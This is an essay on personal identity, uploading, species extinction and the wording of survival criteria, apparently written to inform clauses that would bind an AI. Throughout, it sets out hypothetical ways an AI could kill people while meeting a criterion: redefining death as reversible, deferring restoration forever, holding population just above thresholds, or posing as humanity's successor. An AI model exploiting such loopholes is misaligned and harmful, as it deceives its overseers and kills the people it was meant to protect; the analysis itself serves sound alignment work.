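David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, gives one argument that a person survives uploading and one that they don't. The argument against survival starts with a man called Dave, whose brain is uploaded without being damaged. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave.

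1. If the original brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, he is not Dave when uploading destroys it.
3. So destructive uploading does not preserve Dave.

The argument for survival has silicon circuits replace 1% of Dave's brain each month. Let Daveₙ be the result after n months.

1. Each Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If every step preserves the person, Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.
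3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.

Anyone who rejects the first premise has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person's existence. The same argument works with smaller steps, down to single neurons, which die in everyone's brain without seeming to end anyone's existence. Chalmers then speeds the process up from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of those, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant replacement, which is destructive uploading.

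The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one has a false premise. Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply is that nondestructive uploading divides Dave, who survives as both the original and the upload in the sense that matters to Parfit. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that a person survives gradual uploading because of the intermediate stages, much as a ship stays the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but not if someone builds a duplicate from scratch. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and would happily choose gradual uploading.

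Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two procedures are equivalent for personal identity. That alone is not a reason for optimism about survival. Other philosophers, replying to Chalmers, argue that gradual uploading raises exactly the same problems as scan-and-copy and that there is good reason to be pessimistic about both.

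Robots scanning the dead, as in *AI 2027*, couldn't use the gradual method, because it replaces the parts of a working brain. Chalmers also considers reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from available records such as brain scans, videos, writings and other people's memories. He suggests that anyone who accepts ordinary uploading as survival could accept this too, provided the result works almost exactly like the original brain. Interview transcripts like those used for today's behavioural simulations contain far too little information to produce such a close match.

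The table applies each view to Anna. It assumes that the restored woman is conscious.

| View | Restored once | Restored twice | Never restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity through a working brain | Anna is dead | Anna is dead | Anna is dead |
| Psychological continuity by any reliable cause, without branching | Anna survives | Anna ceases to exist, and there are two new people | Anna is dead |
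| Parfit on what matters | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | As bad as death |
| Closest continuer, if psychological continuity is enough | Anna survives | Anna survives only if one copy is closer to her | Anna is dead |
| Lewis's shared body | One person survives | Two people survive | Anna is dead |
| Animalism | Anna is dead | Anna is dead | Anna is dead |
| Chalmers | Anna may well survive, but he is unsure | She may survive as both, in the sense that matters | No survival |

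The views differ on whether a restored copy of Anna would be Anna, but under all of them she has no future if nobody ever restores her. An AI could leave her unrestored forever and still meet a survival criterion that counts stored files.

### Whether an emulation would feel anything

If the AI grew Anna a new body, there would be no more reason to doubt her consciousness than anyone else's. But an emulation might have no experiences even if it talks convincingly, and in that case, on most views, nobody has survived.

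Chalmers distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that only living systems can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. He sides with the functionalists, and again argues from a case in which silicon parts replace a brain bit by bit. If each silicon part does exactly what the old part did, the person's behaviour never changes. Chalmers expects her consciousness to remain throughout because he finds the two alternatives too implausible. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron could make the difference between a full mental life and none. If it faded gradually, she would insist that nothing had changed while losing her experience of sight or hearing.

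The neuroscientist Anil Seth challenged the assumption in 2025 that computation is enough for consciousness, and argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He doubts that silicon could replace neurons perfectly, because a neuron's function is closely tied to its metabolism. If he is right about that, Chalmers's argument fails at its first step. Seth allows that machine consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains, and an emulation would be more like a brain than any chatbot is.

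Also in 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of co-authors, including Chalmers, proposed checking AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Several of those theories are computational, and a faithful emulation should have whatever computational features the original brain had. The group didn't claim to know that these theories are true, and Chalmers remarks that nobody has a "consciousness meter". An AI that replaced everyone with emulations would therefore risk, on their behalf, leaving nobody to experience anything.

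### How philosophers vote

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include one question about teletransportation and one about uploading:

| Procedure | Survival | Death | Other answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

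The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer, and some respondents gave more than one. Fewer people answered the uploading question, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but a clearly smaller share said that a person survives uploading than said so of the teletransporter. Doubt about digital minds is a likely reason, since the teletransporter produces an ordinary living body.

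In the same survey, 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, 19% a biological view, and 15% the view that identity is a further fact beyond either. Even if everyone who called uploading survival came from the psychological camp, that would be only about

27 ÷ 44 ≈ 61%

of the camp. Many philosophers who think that psychology makes a person who they are therefore seem to doubt that an emulation would be that person. On whether some future AI systems will be conscious, 39% leaned towards yes and 27% towards no. These answers predate today's language models, and opinions may have moved since.

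A survey of philosophers shows that an AI could not cite a consensus for treating uploads as survivors, and that most of the experts who answered lean against that view. However, a survey can't establish who survives.

### While only the file exists

Nothing in Anna's file thinks or feels until somebody uses it, but that alone doesn't make her dead. A person in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds, but if a defibrillator restarts her heart a few minutes later, nobody says she died and someone else took her place.

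A closer comparison is deep hypothermia, in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Cryonics Archive's *Various meanings of death* reports that patients have recovered from temperatures as low as 18 °C, and in one case 9 °C. A mind can therefore stop for a while and start again.

But a hypothermia patient wakes with the brain she had before. Her case is a good model for an AI reviving someone's preserved brain, which Chalmers compares to waking from a long coma. It is a poor model for Anna's case, because her brain is gone. The hypothermia patient also has surgeons who plan to warm her and have done this successfully before, and a family waiting for her. A file in an AI's archive may have none of these.

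Frozen embryos show that living matter can pause for much longer. A boy was born in Ohio from an embryo that had been stored for 30 years. If an embryo is already a human organism, an animalist can say that he existed the whole time. On a psychological view, no person existed during storage, because the embryo had never had a thought. On either view, we can't learn from this case whether a mind can pause for decades.

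### How "irreversible" could become a loophole

The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law that most American states adopted in some form, defines death as the "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", or of all functions of the entire brain. The 2023 guideline on brain death from four American medical societies replaces "irreversible" with "permanent", which means that the lost function won't return on its own and nobody will try to restore it, even if someone could.

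Doctors already rely on the difference between permanent and irreversible loss. When a patient has refused resuscitation and her heart stops, they may declare her dead within minutes, although, as Merkle points out in *Information-Theoretic Death*, someone could still have revived her. Her loss is permanent because everyone will respect her wishes, even though it may still be reversible.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who supports cryonics, wants a definition of death that doesn't change with medical technology. He considers people dead only when the structures that encode their memory and personality are so disrupted that they can't be recovered even in principle. He gives the example of a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but the data on its disk may be intact, and someone could repair it with enough effort. Cremation, by contrast, destroys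 the information. An essay from the IEET, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, goes further, suggesting that some people whose brain information is intact should count as alive, in the sense that their conscious lives can resume later.

An AI could use these ideas to argue that Anna isn't dead. It could define death as an irreversible loss, then reason that Anna's loss is reversible because her file contains everything needed to restore her and the AI can build whatever machines the job requires. The same argument would cover anyone else with a backup, so the AI could destroy 8 billion brains in this way and report no deaths.

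This argument assumes that whoever wakes from the file would be Anna, which most of the philosophers in the survey appear to doubt. It also treats the possibility of restoration as if it were restoration. If "permanent" replaces "irreversible", Anna's status would depend on whether anyone is going to restore her, and only the AI could do so. If it doesn't intend to restore her, it can't use the file to show that she is alive.

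The AI could still put off deciding whether to restore Anna. Each year it could truthfully report that she can be restored and that nobody has decided against it. These reports could stay true for a billion years without anyone restoring her, and there would be no visible point at which she became dead.

A rough formula shows how little a safe archive achieves by itself. Suppose that each year there is a small chance r that somebody restores Anna and a small chance h that her file is lost first. If these chances stay the same, the chance that anyone ever restores her is

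r ÷ (r + h).

With r at 0.01% and h at 0.1%, the chance is about 9%. Making the archive ten times safer raises it to 50%, but if r is zero, the chance is zero however safe the archive is. Anna's overall chance of survival also depends on whether the scan recorded enough and whether the restored person would be her. If each of these has a chance of one half, the 50% falls to 12.5%.

We have little reason to assume that r is high. Chalmers doubts that our successors would want to reconstruct everyone they had records of.

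Anna wouldn't notice the wait, even if it lasted a million years. Parfit's traveller loses consciousness for about an hour and seems to wake a moment later. But during the wait Anna could lose nearly everything she had reason to wake up for. Her children might be in storage too, or have died without a backup, and her work and country might be gone. If the AI had scanned her a year before killing her, the restored woman would also have no memory of that year.

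Merkle meant his definition to support a different conclusion. He describes death as the point where the moral obligation to look after a patient ends. If Anna isn't dead, somebody still has a duty to care for her and revive her when they can. An AI that used the definition but ignored the duty would be like a hospital that put healthy people into comas with no plans to wake them, and defended this by saying they were still alive.

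### What counts as killing in the AI debate

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave rough odds that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He excluded cases where the AI "cryonically preserves everyone's brains and then revives people later". He counted people as dead if their uploads stayed paused forever or if they would reject the upload even on reflection, and he was willing to count people changed in ways they would find horrifying as dead too.

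By this standard, the AI hasn't killed Anna if she would be fine with the upload on reflection and the AI eventually runs her, but it has if it never runs her. Whether it killed her last Tuesday may therefore depend on what it does in a million years. That sounds odd, but whether the medical word "permanent" applies also depends on later events, and Greenblatt was estimating what would happen to people, so the eventual outcome is what matters. His standard would work much less well as a test for an AI to apply to itself, because the AI could always say that it hadn't finished.

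Greenblatt accepted that consent is messy when a person would approve only afterwards. One reader imagined an AI that lets people choose between death, a basic life in a shelter, and an upload with a far higher standard of living. Most people might choose the upload, but the reader called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". Another reader expected that many religious people would fear being uploaded and traded to aliens more than death.

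Nate Soares replied to Greenblatt that most ways of keeping backups would pass through a step that most people would call death. He thought the ordinary concept becomes "dodgy" in such cases. He asked what to say if an AI sold copies of someone several times, if a copy first ran in an alien zoo billions of years later, or if the aliens distorted the person's mind before restoring it.

The theories of identity disagree about these cases or leave them vague. Selling a person's copy several times would end that person under the no-branching condition, while for Parfit each sale might be about as good as survival. None of the theories limits how long a gap can last, so a billion years is no worse for identity than an hour, though it may be much worse for the person's life. Distortion is a matter of degree. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of her mind if it happened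 gradually, with each stage psychologically continuous with the last. A buyer who rewrote Anna's memories and loyalties before waking her would break most of that continuity at once.

Soares called the topic a tangent, because he cares more about who controls the future than about what happens to the backups. In the comments on his post, he argued that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end, and that a warning about AI likewise doesn't need a caveat that aliens might restore people. A commenter objected that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed, so telling them that they almost certainly will be is misleading if it is false.

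In a related discussion, one participant thought most reasonable people would consider a few abused brain scans equivalent to everyone being killed. Others answered that the two sides had different outcomes in mind. Some writers who say an AI might not kill everyone picture a hard drive of brain states kept for trade, while others picture most people living fairly normal lives on Earth under an AI's surveillance. One of them expected the average person to find the hard drive much more alarming.

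## Whether humanity survives if only copies remain

Humanity might survive even if Anna and everyone else alive today died and no copy of them counted as their survival, as it does whenever one generation replaces another. Whether it could also survive a period with no living members, or continue in machines, depends on what "humanity" refers to. Biologists and philosophers have given very different answers.

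Consider three hypothetical cases in which every living human dies. In the first, an AI keeps a bank of frozen cells and never opens it. In the second, it runs emulations of everyone as a society, with friendships, work and art. In the third, it leaves the cells frozen for a thousand years and then grows a new human population from them. All three cases assume, for the sake of argument, that the technology works and that any emulations are conscious.

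### How biologists decide that a species is extinct

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the best-known official record of extinctions. Under its categories (IUCN, 2012), a species is Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". It is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in cultivation, in captivity, or in a naturalised population well outside its past range. If an AI kept the last people in sealed shelters, humanity might be Extinct in the Wild. If it kept only emulations or frozen cells, humanity would be Extinct, unless a frozen cell counts as an individual.

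Conservationists disagree about whether a plant species survives if only its stored seeds remain. Dalrymple and Abeli (2019), in *Ex situ seed banks and the IUCN Red List*, point out that IUCN treats seeds in wild soil as immature individuals, so a species can escape extinction even after every grown plant has died. Seeds in a freezer didn't count, so a species that survived only in a seed bank was classed as Extinct, while one that survived as plants in a botanic garden was classed as Extinct in the Wild. Botanists declared the grass *Bromus bromoideus* extinct around 1930 and nearly forgot about it until someone happened to find stored seeds. The seeds grew, and the grass is now listed as Extinct in the Wild.

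Dalrymple and Abeli want IUCN to treat viable seeds in a good store like plants in a botanic garden, provided there are enough of them to restore the species. The comparison with a human genome bank is imperfect, because a seed starts growing by itself when conditions are right, whereas a frozen embryo needs a womb and a frozen skin cell needs an egg as well. Their reasons are partly practical, since conservation programmes tend to drop a species once it is listed as Extinct, and a milder label would encourage people to bring it back. The milder label would have the opposite effect on an AI that used it to judge whether humanity had survived, because the AI would have no further reason to thaw the cells.

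Novak (2018), who works for the conservation group Revive & Restore, makes a similar case for animals in *De-Extinction*. He regards any cell that could be made to grow into an animal as an individual of its species. By his count, the bucardo, the wild goat whose clone died within minutes of birth, has no many-celled individuals and several million frozen single-celled ones. He calls such a species "evolutionarily torpid" instead of extinct, because it has stopped reproducing, and therefore evolving, but hasn't disappeared.

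Novak also considers the northern white rhino. When he wrote, two adults were alive and scientists had frozen cells from a dozen genetic lineages. The last adult may die before scientists can produce a calf from the cells. He argues that the calf would still belong to the same genetic lineage, so its birth would be a recovery rather than a return from extinction.

On this view, a bank of frozen human cells would make humanity torpid, but a file of DNA sequences would not, since a file can't grow into anything. Novak intends torpor to be a category of endangerment, which calls for a rescue, but an AI could easily adopt the category without attempting one. Counting each cell as an individual would also mean that ten grams of one person's frozen tissue, at roughly a billion cells per gram, contains more individuals than there are people alive today.

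Odenbaugh, Slater and Lean (2023), in *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction*, consider the worry that such views make extinction meaningless, because any lost species might return. They answer that nobody can recover information from DNA after about 1.5 million years, so at least the older losses are final. This is a good answer for fossils, but an AI could keep recopying its archive before it decayed, so on these views nobody could ever declare humanity extinct.

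IUCN is stricter about revived animals. Its *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016) assumes that no current method can produce a faithful replica of an extinct species, because of differences in genes, gene regulation, behaviour and physiology, so it calls a revived animal a proxy. Novak objects that, by the same reasoning, the black-footed ferrets alive today would be only proxies for an extinct species, because captive breeding also changes how animals behave and how their genes are regulated.

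In its guidance, IUCN warns of a moral hazard, in which people take more risks with living species because they expect somebody else to repair the damage later. It says that nobody should suspend efforts to prevent an extinction, even temporarily, in the hope of reviving the species afterwards, whether or not suitable frozen samples exist. An AI that let people die because it had a genome bank would be doing almost exactly what IUCN advises against.

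### Whether a species can return after a gap

David Hull, a philosopher of biology, explained one view of species by comparing them to gold. If every gold atom vanished and new ones formed later, the new atoms would be gold too, because anything with atomic number 79 is gold. Gold is a kind, and a kind can lose all its instances and later gain new ones. If being human is also a matter of having certain features, such as a genome within a certain range, then people grown after a thousand years with no living humans would be as human as anyone alive now.

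Hull rejected this view. He and the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is a historical individual, more like a single organism than like gold. Its members are parts of it, and it begins at a particular time and place and eventually ends. Ghiselin wrote of individuals in general, "Once it ceases to exist it is gone forever." Hull imagined wild turkeys giving rise to birds genetically identical to dodos. He thought they would be a new species because they would not be descended from dodos.

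This theory fits evolution well. Members of a species differ genetically, and the species changes over time, so no fixed list of features defines a species the way an atomic number defines gold. If Hull and Ghiselin are right, humanity ends when the last human dies, and the people grown a thousand years later belong to a new species that closely resembles the old one.

Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, accept that species may be individuals but deny that this rules out a gap in a species' existence. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and puts it back together later, many people would say that the owner gets the same watch back. Hull had argued that a species must be continuous because reproduction never happens at a distance. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that this is only how reproduction normally works, and that the question is whether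 people could restart it by other means.

The later organisms still need the right causal link to the earlier ones. If biologists altered elephants to tolerate cold and took only aesthetic inspiration from mammoths, mammoths would have influenced the result, but Slater and Clatterbuck doubt that the result would be a mammoth. Copying DNA from a mammoth's remains provides a much better link. In their most persuasive example, a disease wipes out every potato, and someone grows new plants from stored seed a thousand years later. Slater and Clatterbuck find it "overwhelmingly plausible" that these would still be potatoes.

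The seeds in that example grow much as they always did, while people grown from frozen cells would need cloning and artificial wombs. Odenbaugh and colleagues answer this objection with in vitro fertilisation. A baby conceived in a dish is plainly human, so technical help with reproduction doesn't by itself break the link. People grown from frozen cells after a thousand years would therefore have nearly as good a claim to be human as the potatoes have to be potatoes. DNA built from a data file is a weaker link, since no original cell survives. But ordinary reproduction doesn't pass down the same molecules for long either, so the difference may be small.

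Emulations also have a causal link to earlier humans, but they have no cells or genes and can't have children, so they would not belong to *Homo sapiens* on any usual biological account. The bioengineered creatures in *AI 2027* are harder to classify. One common definition of a species groups organisms that can interbreed. Corgis can interbreed with wolves, so creatures that differ from people as corgis differ from wolves might count as human.

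Some people hold that extinction is final by definition. Odenbaugh and colleagues reconcile this with a species' return by saying that we were wrong to think it had gone extinct. But then nobody can know whether a stored species is extinct until somebody restores it or the record is lost. An AI could exploit this by putting off deciding whether to restore humanity, as it could with Anna.

Slater and Clatterbuck conclude that no single concept of species is correct for every purpose. An ecologist might count a revived animal as a mammoth if it knocks down trees as mammoths did, while someone studying mammoth behaviour might not. This flexibility is sensible in biology, but it is dangerous in a survival criterion because an AI could choose whichever concept took the fewest resources to satisfy. Their approach gives a reason to reject that choice, because the purpose of the question is supposed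 to determine the concept, and people who ask an AI to keep humanity alive are not trying to classify organisms.

### Humanity as more than a species

In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns uses three imaginary cases to argue that people want to preserve more than the species. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the last, everyone lives a wretched life. *Homo sapiens* still exists in all three, but she thinks humanity has ended.

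If reason, culture and flourishing are what matter, beings other than humans might have them too. Nick Bostrom wrote in 2013 that there is no reason to think the biological idea of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". He thinks it could be very desirable for people to change themselves, even if they could no longer interbreed with anyone like us. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord gives a moral reason for defining "humanity" widely. He argues that humans are the only beings we know of who can respond to moral arguments and choose to do what is best, so if they fail, that capacity disappears from the world. In the passages that Finneron-Burns quotes, Ord adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that humans create.

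Evolution provides a good argument for this view. Our descendants might gradually evolve into another species with greater abilities than ours, and few writers on extinction would call that a disaster. If the slow loss of *Homo sapiens* would be acceptable, it isn't obvious why a faster, technological change with an equally good result would be worse.

Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. If only a society of emulations remained, the extinction would be terminal but not final. If only a genome bank remained and nobody ever opened it, the extinction would be both, unless the AI counted as a successor. If new humans were created after a thousand years, neither term would apply, because the species would not have disappeared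 forever.

Finneron-Burns defines humanity more narrowly, as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would be extinct if emulations replaced everyone, however clever and happy the emulations were. She accepts that she must explain why bodies matter, and finds a possible explanation in Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". It may matter to us that humans do science and make music, because we feel a kinship with our own kind, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe which species does these things.

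Williams thought humans could favor their own species without justifying it from a standpoint outside humanity. He imagined benevolent aliens, wiser than us, whose plans for a better world conflicted with what humans wanted for themselves. He thought the remaining question would then be which side you are on. Critics compare loyalty to one's species with racism. Williams replied that people openly offer "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, whereas racists have usually felt the need to invent another justification, such as claims about intelligence.

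The appeal to kinship seems stronger against replacement by unfamiliar machines than against replacement by emulations. Emulations would remember human childhoods, speak human languages and miss the people they had loved. Many of us might feel that they were our own kind. Finneron-Burns would then need another reason to insist that survivors have bodies.

### Replacing people with something better

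Derek Shiller argues for going further in "In defence of artificial replacement" (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the cost to ourselves is comparatively small.
2. We may one day be able to create artificial beings with much better lives than humans have.
3. Resources are limited, so supporting humans would leave less for these beings.
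4. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

He writes, in a line that Finneron-Burns quotes, that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". Several common views about extinction make this conclusion hard to reject. Someone who thinks extinction would be bad because it prevents a great many happy lives should welcome a larger number of happier lives. Someone who cares about future art and science should want the best artists and scientists, whatever they are made of. Finneron-Burns notes that people who hold such views have to explain what, if anything, would be wrong with replacement.

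The first premise is much less useful to an AI that wants to kill people. Death would be a serious harm to the 8 billion people killed, and even a voluntary end to having children would be a great loss to many. At most, the argument supports a gradual handover to artificial beings that lets living people live out their lives, and only if those beings are conscious and better off.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist even a painless replacement. In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011 after his death, he argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep that particular thing, in addition to our reason to keep total value high. Someone who would destroy it for a slightly better substitute values only the worth it contains, not the thing itself.

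Slater and Clatterbuck make a related point by comparing a revived species to a replica of the *Mona Lisa*. If the painting burned and someone made a replica that matched it molecule for molecule, the replica would look just as good, but Leonardo da Vinci would not have painted it. They allow that a revived species might lack the part of the lost species' value that came from its long independent history. For the purposes of someone who cares about that history, it may not count as the same species.

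A simplified inequality shows where Shiller and Cohen differ. Let E be the value of what exists, N the value of its replacement, and k the extra weight that Cohen gives to something because it already exists. Someone who cares only about total value replaces it if

N > E,

while someone who agrees with Cohen replaces it only if

N > E + k.

An equal substitute fails Cohen's test, but Cohen did not think that existing things should always be kept over better replacements. This matters when copies take few resources. If an AI could support thousands of happy emulations with what one person uses, their combined value might exceed any fixed extra weight given to that person. Cohen's argument therefore protects people less well than a rule against killing them, which doesn't weaken as the number of replacements grows.

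His argument also protects only what exists at the time. It gives people a reason to preserve humanity now, but it would equally protect a society of emulations that had existed for centuries. Humans regrown from the genome bank could not use it to justify deleting the emulations and taking over their computers.

### What a gap destroys

The people grown after a thousand years belong to the human species on most of these views, but they may have lost a great deal. In "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), Johann Frick imagines successive human generations, none of which knows that earlier ones existed, so each starts from scratch. In the passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he accepts that the species survives but says that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost".

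Frick's generations have human bodies and minds, and each may contain brilliant people. But nobody continues the work of an earlier generation. A mathematician can't build on a proof from the previous generation, and nobody can keep a promise to the dead or repair an old injustice. Finneron-Burns suggests that these people lack, among other things, connections to past and future people and to what those people have done or will do.

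The loss depends on what the AI keeps and teaches as well as on the length of the gap. If the AI kept a good library and taught the new children to use it, they could read Homer and continue a line of research from 2026. They might then inherit more after a thousand-year gap than Frick's isolated generations inherit with no gap. If the AI kept only genomes, the children would be almost exactly like one of Frick's generations, except that the AI would know who had lived before them.

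Even with a perfect library, some connections to the past would be lost. The children would learn every language from recordings and machines, because no earlier speakers would be left. No one they met would have known anybody from before the gap, and the families and institutions in the records would have no surviving members. The new humans might feel about us as we feel about the Sumerians, whose writing we can read but whose way of life ended long ago. That would still be much better than having no record of the past, and they would be no less human.

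Frick believes humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that we have reason to ensure that it flourishes rather than merely "grimly soldiers on". He also points out that valuing something doesn't commit us to wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns illustrates this with the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people can cherish without building another. But she thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones as they die. On her comparison, a genome bank is like a packet of seeds from a felled forest, which isn't itself a forest but might be used to grow one.

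### The three outcomes compared

The table applies the main views to each outcome. Some entries extend a view to a case its author did not discuss.

| View | Genome bank that nobody opens | Society of emulations | New humans after a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUCN categories | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct during the gap, then probably relisted, as the grass was |
| Novak | Torpid, not extinct | Extinct, unless living cells also remain | Recovered without having been extinct |
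| Species as kinds | No humans exist | No humans exist | Humans exist again |
| Hull and Ghiselin | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct, and the new people are another species |
| Torres | Terminal and final extinction | Terminal extinction only | Neither |
| Bostrom and Ord | Humanity has ended, unless the AI itself counts | Humanity continues | Humanity exists again |
| Finneron-Burns | Extinct | Extinct | Humanity exists again if the new people have a culture and flourish |

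Only Novak counts the unopened bank as a surviving species, and he would expect someone to rescue it. Bostrom and Ord allow many kinds of beings to belong to humanity, but their definitions require such beings to exist. Bostrom counts even a small population living in misery as an existential catastrophe, and Ord describes extinction as leaving a world "bereft of human flourishing". No one is flourishing in a frozen archive, so an AI can't use their definitions to justify keeping only an archive.

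A society of emulations fits the wide definitions, but killing people to create one would still be unacceptable. France would survive the murder of any one French citizen, and no court would accept this as a defence. Similarly, humanity could continue in the emulations even if the AI had murdered every person they were copied from. Finneron-Burns notes that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict. An AI that pursued only the good of humanity might harm or kill people whenever this made humanity likely to last longer.

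The AI might also claim that it is humanity's successor, which Bostrom's phrase about intelligent life from Earth would allow. But Ord includes new beings because they could recognise what is right and act on it, and an AI that had killed everyone to make room for its factories would fit that description very poorly.

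## Clauses that require living, continuous humans, and what each lets through

People who bet on human extinction need a rule for deciding who has won. The forecasting site Metaculus has had one since a user called jzima (2017) posted *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* A prediction market on whether anyone would be alive on 1 January 2030 later borrowed the site's definition of humans as biological creatures who descend from people living around the year 2000 "via a chain of live births from mothers", or who could have viable offspring with those people. AIs and emulations don't count, so if everyone had uploaded by 2030, the market would pay those who had bet on extinction.

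The two halves of this definition let through different substitutes. People grown from a genome bank in artificial wombs would fail the first half, because no mother gave birth to them. They would pass the second half even if everyone from 2000 had been dead for a thousand years, because it requires only that they could have had children with people from 2000. The first half sets no limit on how much each generation can differ from the last. If human mothers gave birth to the first of the office creatures in *AI 2027*, and those creatures gave birth to the next, the whole line would count as human.

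Changing the "or" to "and" would exclude the regrown people, but also some people who are plainly human, such as anyone infertile. It might still admit the creatures, since animals as different as corgis and wolves can interbreed.

The market's rule also requires only one living person on one date. If every human died in 2027 and a machine delivered one healthy baby in December 2029, humanity would count as surviving. This hardly matters in a bet, because no bettor can arrange such a result, but an AI with the same rule as its survival criterion might be able to.

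### A minimum population

In 2022, 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated various dangers to humanity. According to Williams, who summarised some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, a creature counted as human if it met any of three criteria: it could trace its ancestry through live births to people alive in 2022, it could have viable offspring with them, or at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify it as *Homo*. The genus *Homo* includes Neanderthals, so if an AI let everyone die and then recreated Neanderthals, they would count as human under the third criterion.

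The tournament was stricter about numbers. Hadshar, in another summary, reports that it asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction "or reduce the global population below 5,000". By 2100, the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and 3% among AI experts. A later Metaculus question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), uses the same threshold. As a limit on what an AI may do, it is very low:

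5,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00006%.

An AI could kill 99.99994% of people without crossing it.

For a later study, the institute added a duration, defining an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, continuously for at least a million years. The institute's researchers explain in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that they had struggled to find satisfying criteria for vaguer ideas such as an unrecoverable dystopia. The long duration suits forecasters, who want to distinguish a permanent collapse from a temporary one, but an AI could easily get round it by keeping the population at 10,000 for 999,999 years, raising it above a million for a day, and starting again. Its factories alone could keep world output above $1 trillion a year.

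### Building a clause step by step

None of these definitions was meant to restrain an AI. The clause below is based on an analysis of what wording for that purpose would need. It is not a published standard, and nobody has adopted it.

A criterion could first require at least one biologically living human on some final date. That would exclude DNA files, brain scans, emulations and behavioural simulations, but "living" needs a careful definition. Genetic Literacy Project's *Defining life* (2019) reproduces a proposal to define life as the property of an organism with a genetic code that allows for "reproduction, natural selection, and individual mortality". Mind Matters (2019) describes the proposal as a way to make it harder to argue that machines deserve rights. The definition excludes machines, but a frozen embryo seems to qualify because it has a genetic code and can die.

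A legal definition of a person can also let stored embryos count as living humans. *Defining the Essence of Being Human* (Parasidis, 2012) describes a 2011 Mississippi ballot proposal, which voters rejected, that would have made every human being a "person" from fertilisation. Under that wording, a freezer of 5,000 embryos would reach the tournament's minimum population. The clause should therefore count only people who have been born, or have finished developing in an artificial womb, and whose bodies are working. A population regrown after a gap would still pass if it existed by the final date.

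Requiring living humans at every moment excludes that population. It also gives the AI a task that it can never be sure of completing. If humanity faced a one-in-a-million risk of extinction every year, its chance of lasting a million years would be

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%,

and its chance of lasting ten million years would be about 0.005%. An AI told to guarantee survival forever could always justify spending more on safety, or taking more freedom from people, to reduce the risk a little further. A sensible designer would set a time limit or a tolerable level of yearly risk. Even then, the AI could satisfy the clause by keeping one person alive and raising a replacement before that person died.

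Requiring at least N living humans rules out the lone survivor, but N is hard to choose. An N close to today's population prevents mass killing, but it also puts the AI in conflict with people who want small families. Williams cites modelling by Spears and colleagues of a world in which women have an average of 1.2 children, compared with about 2.3 when the tournament took place. Each generation would be a little under 60% as large as the one before, so the population would soon fall below 8 billion, and the AI might press people to have children or grow babies that nobody had asked for. A low N leaves people free to have small families but does little to protect them from being killed. At the same birth rate, the population would take about 26 generations, or nearly 800 years, to fall below 5,000.

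Whatever minimum population N a clause sets, the AI could grow N new people from stored genomes while the old population was still alive, and then let the old population die. The number of living people would never fall below N. A clause requiring unbroken descent would exclude this, because a new person would count only if, at birth, they had a living parent who already counted, whether through genes, pregnancy or adoption. Including adoption means that babies from donated embryos count. Adoption would have to mean raising the child, or a few survivors could adopt millions on paper. Even with this clause, the AI could keep 5,000 people and their descendants alive and kill everyone else.

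So far the clause protects only the species. Individuals need a separate rule that the AI must never make anyone more likely to die than they would have been without it. Requiring that everyone now alive stay alive won't work, because people grow old, and an AI that took the requirement literally might freeze them. The rule on risk should also cover people born later, since otherwise it would lapse after about 120 years, when everyone alive today would be dead.

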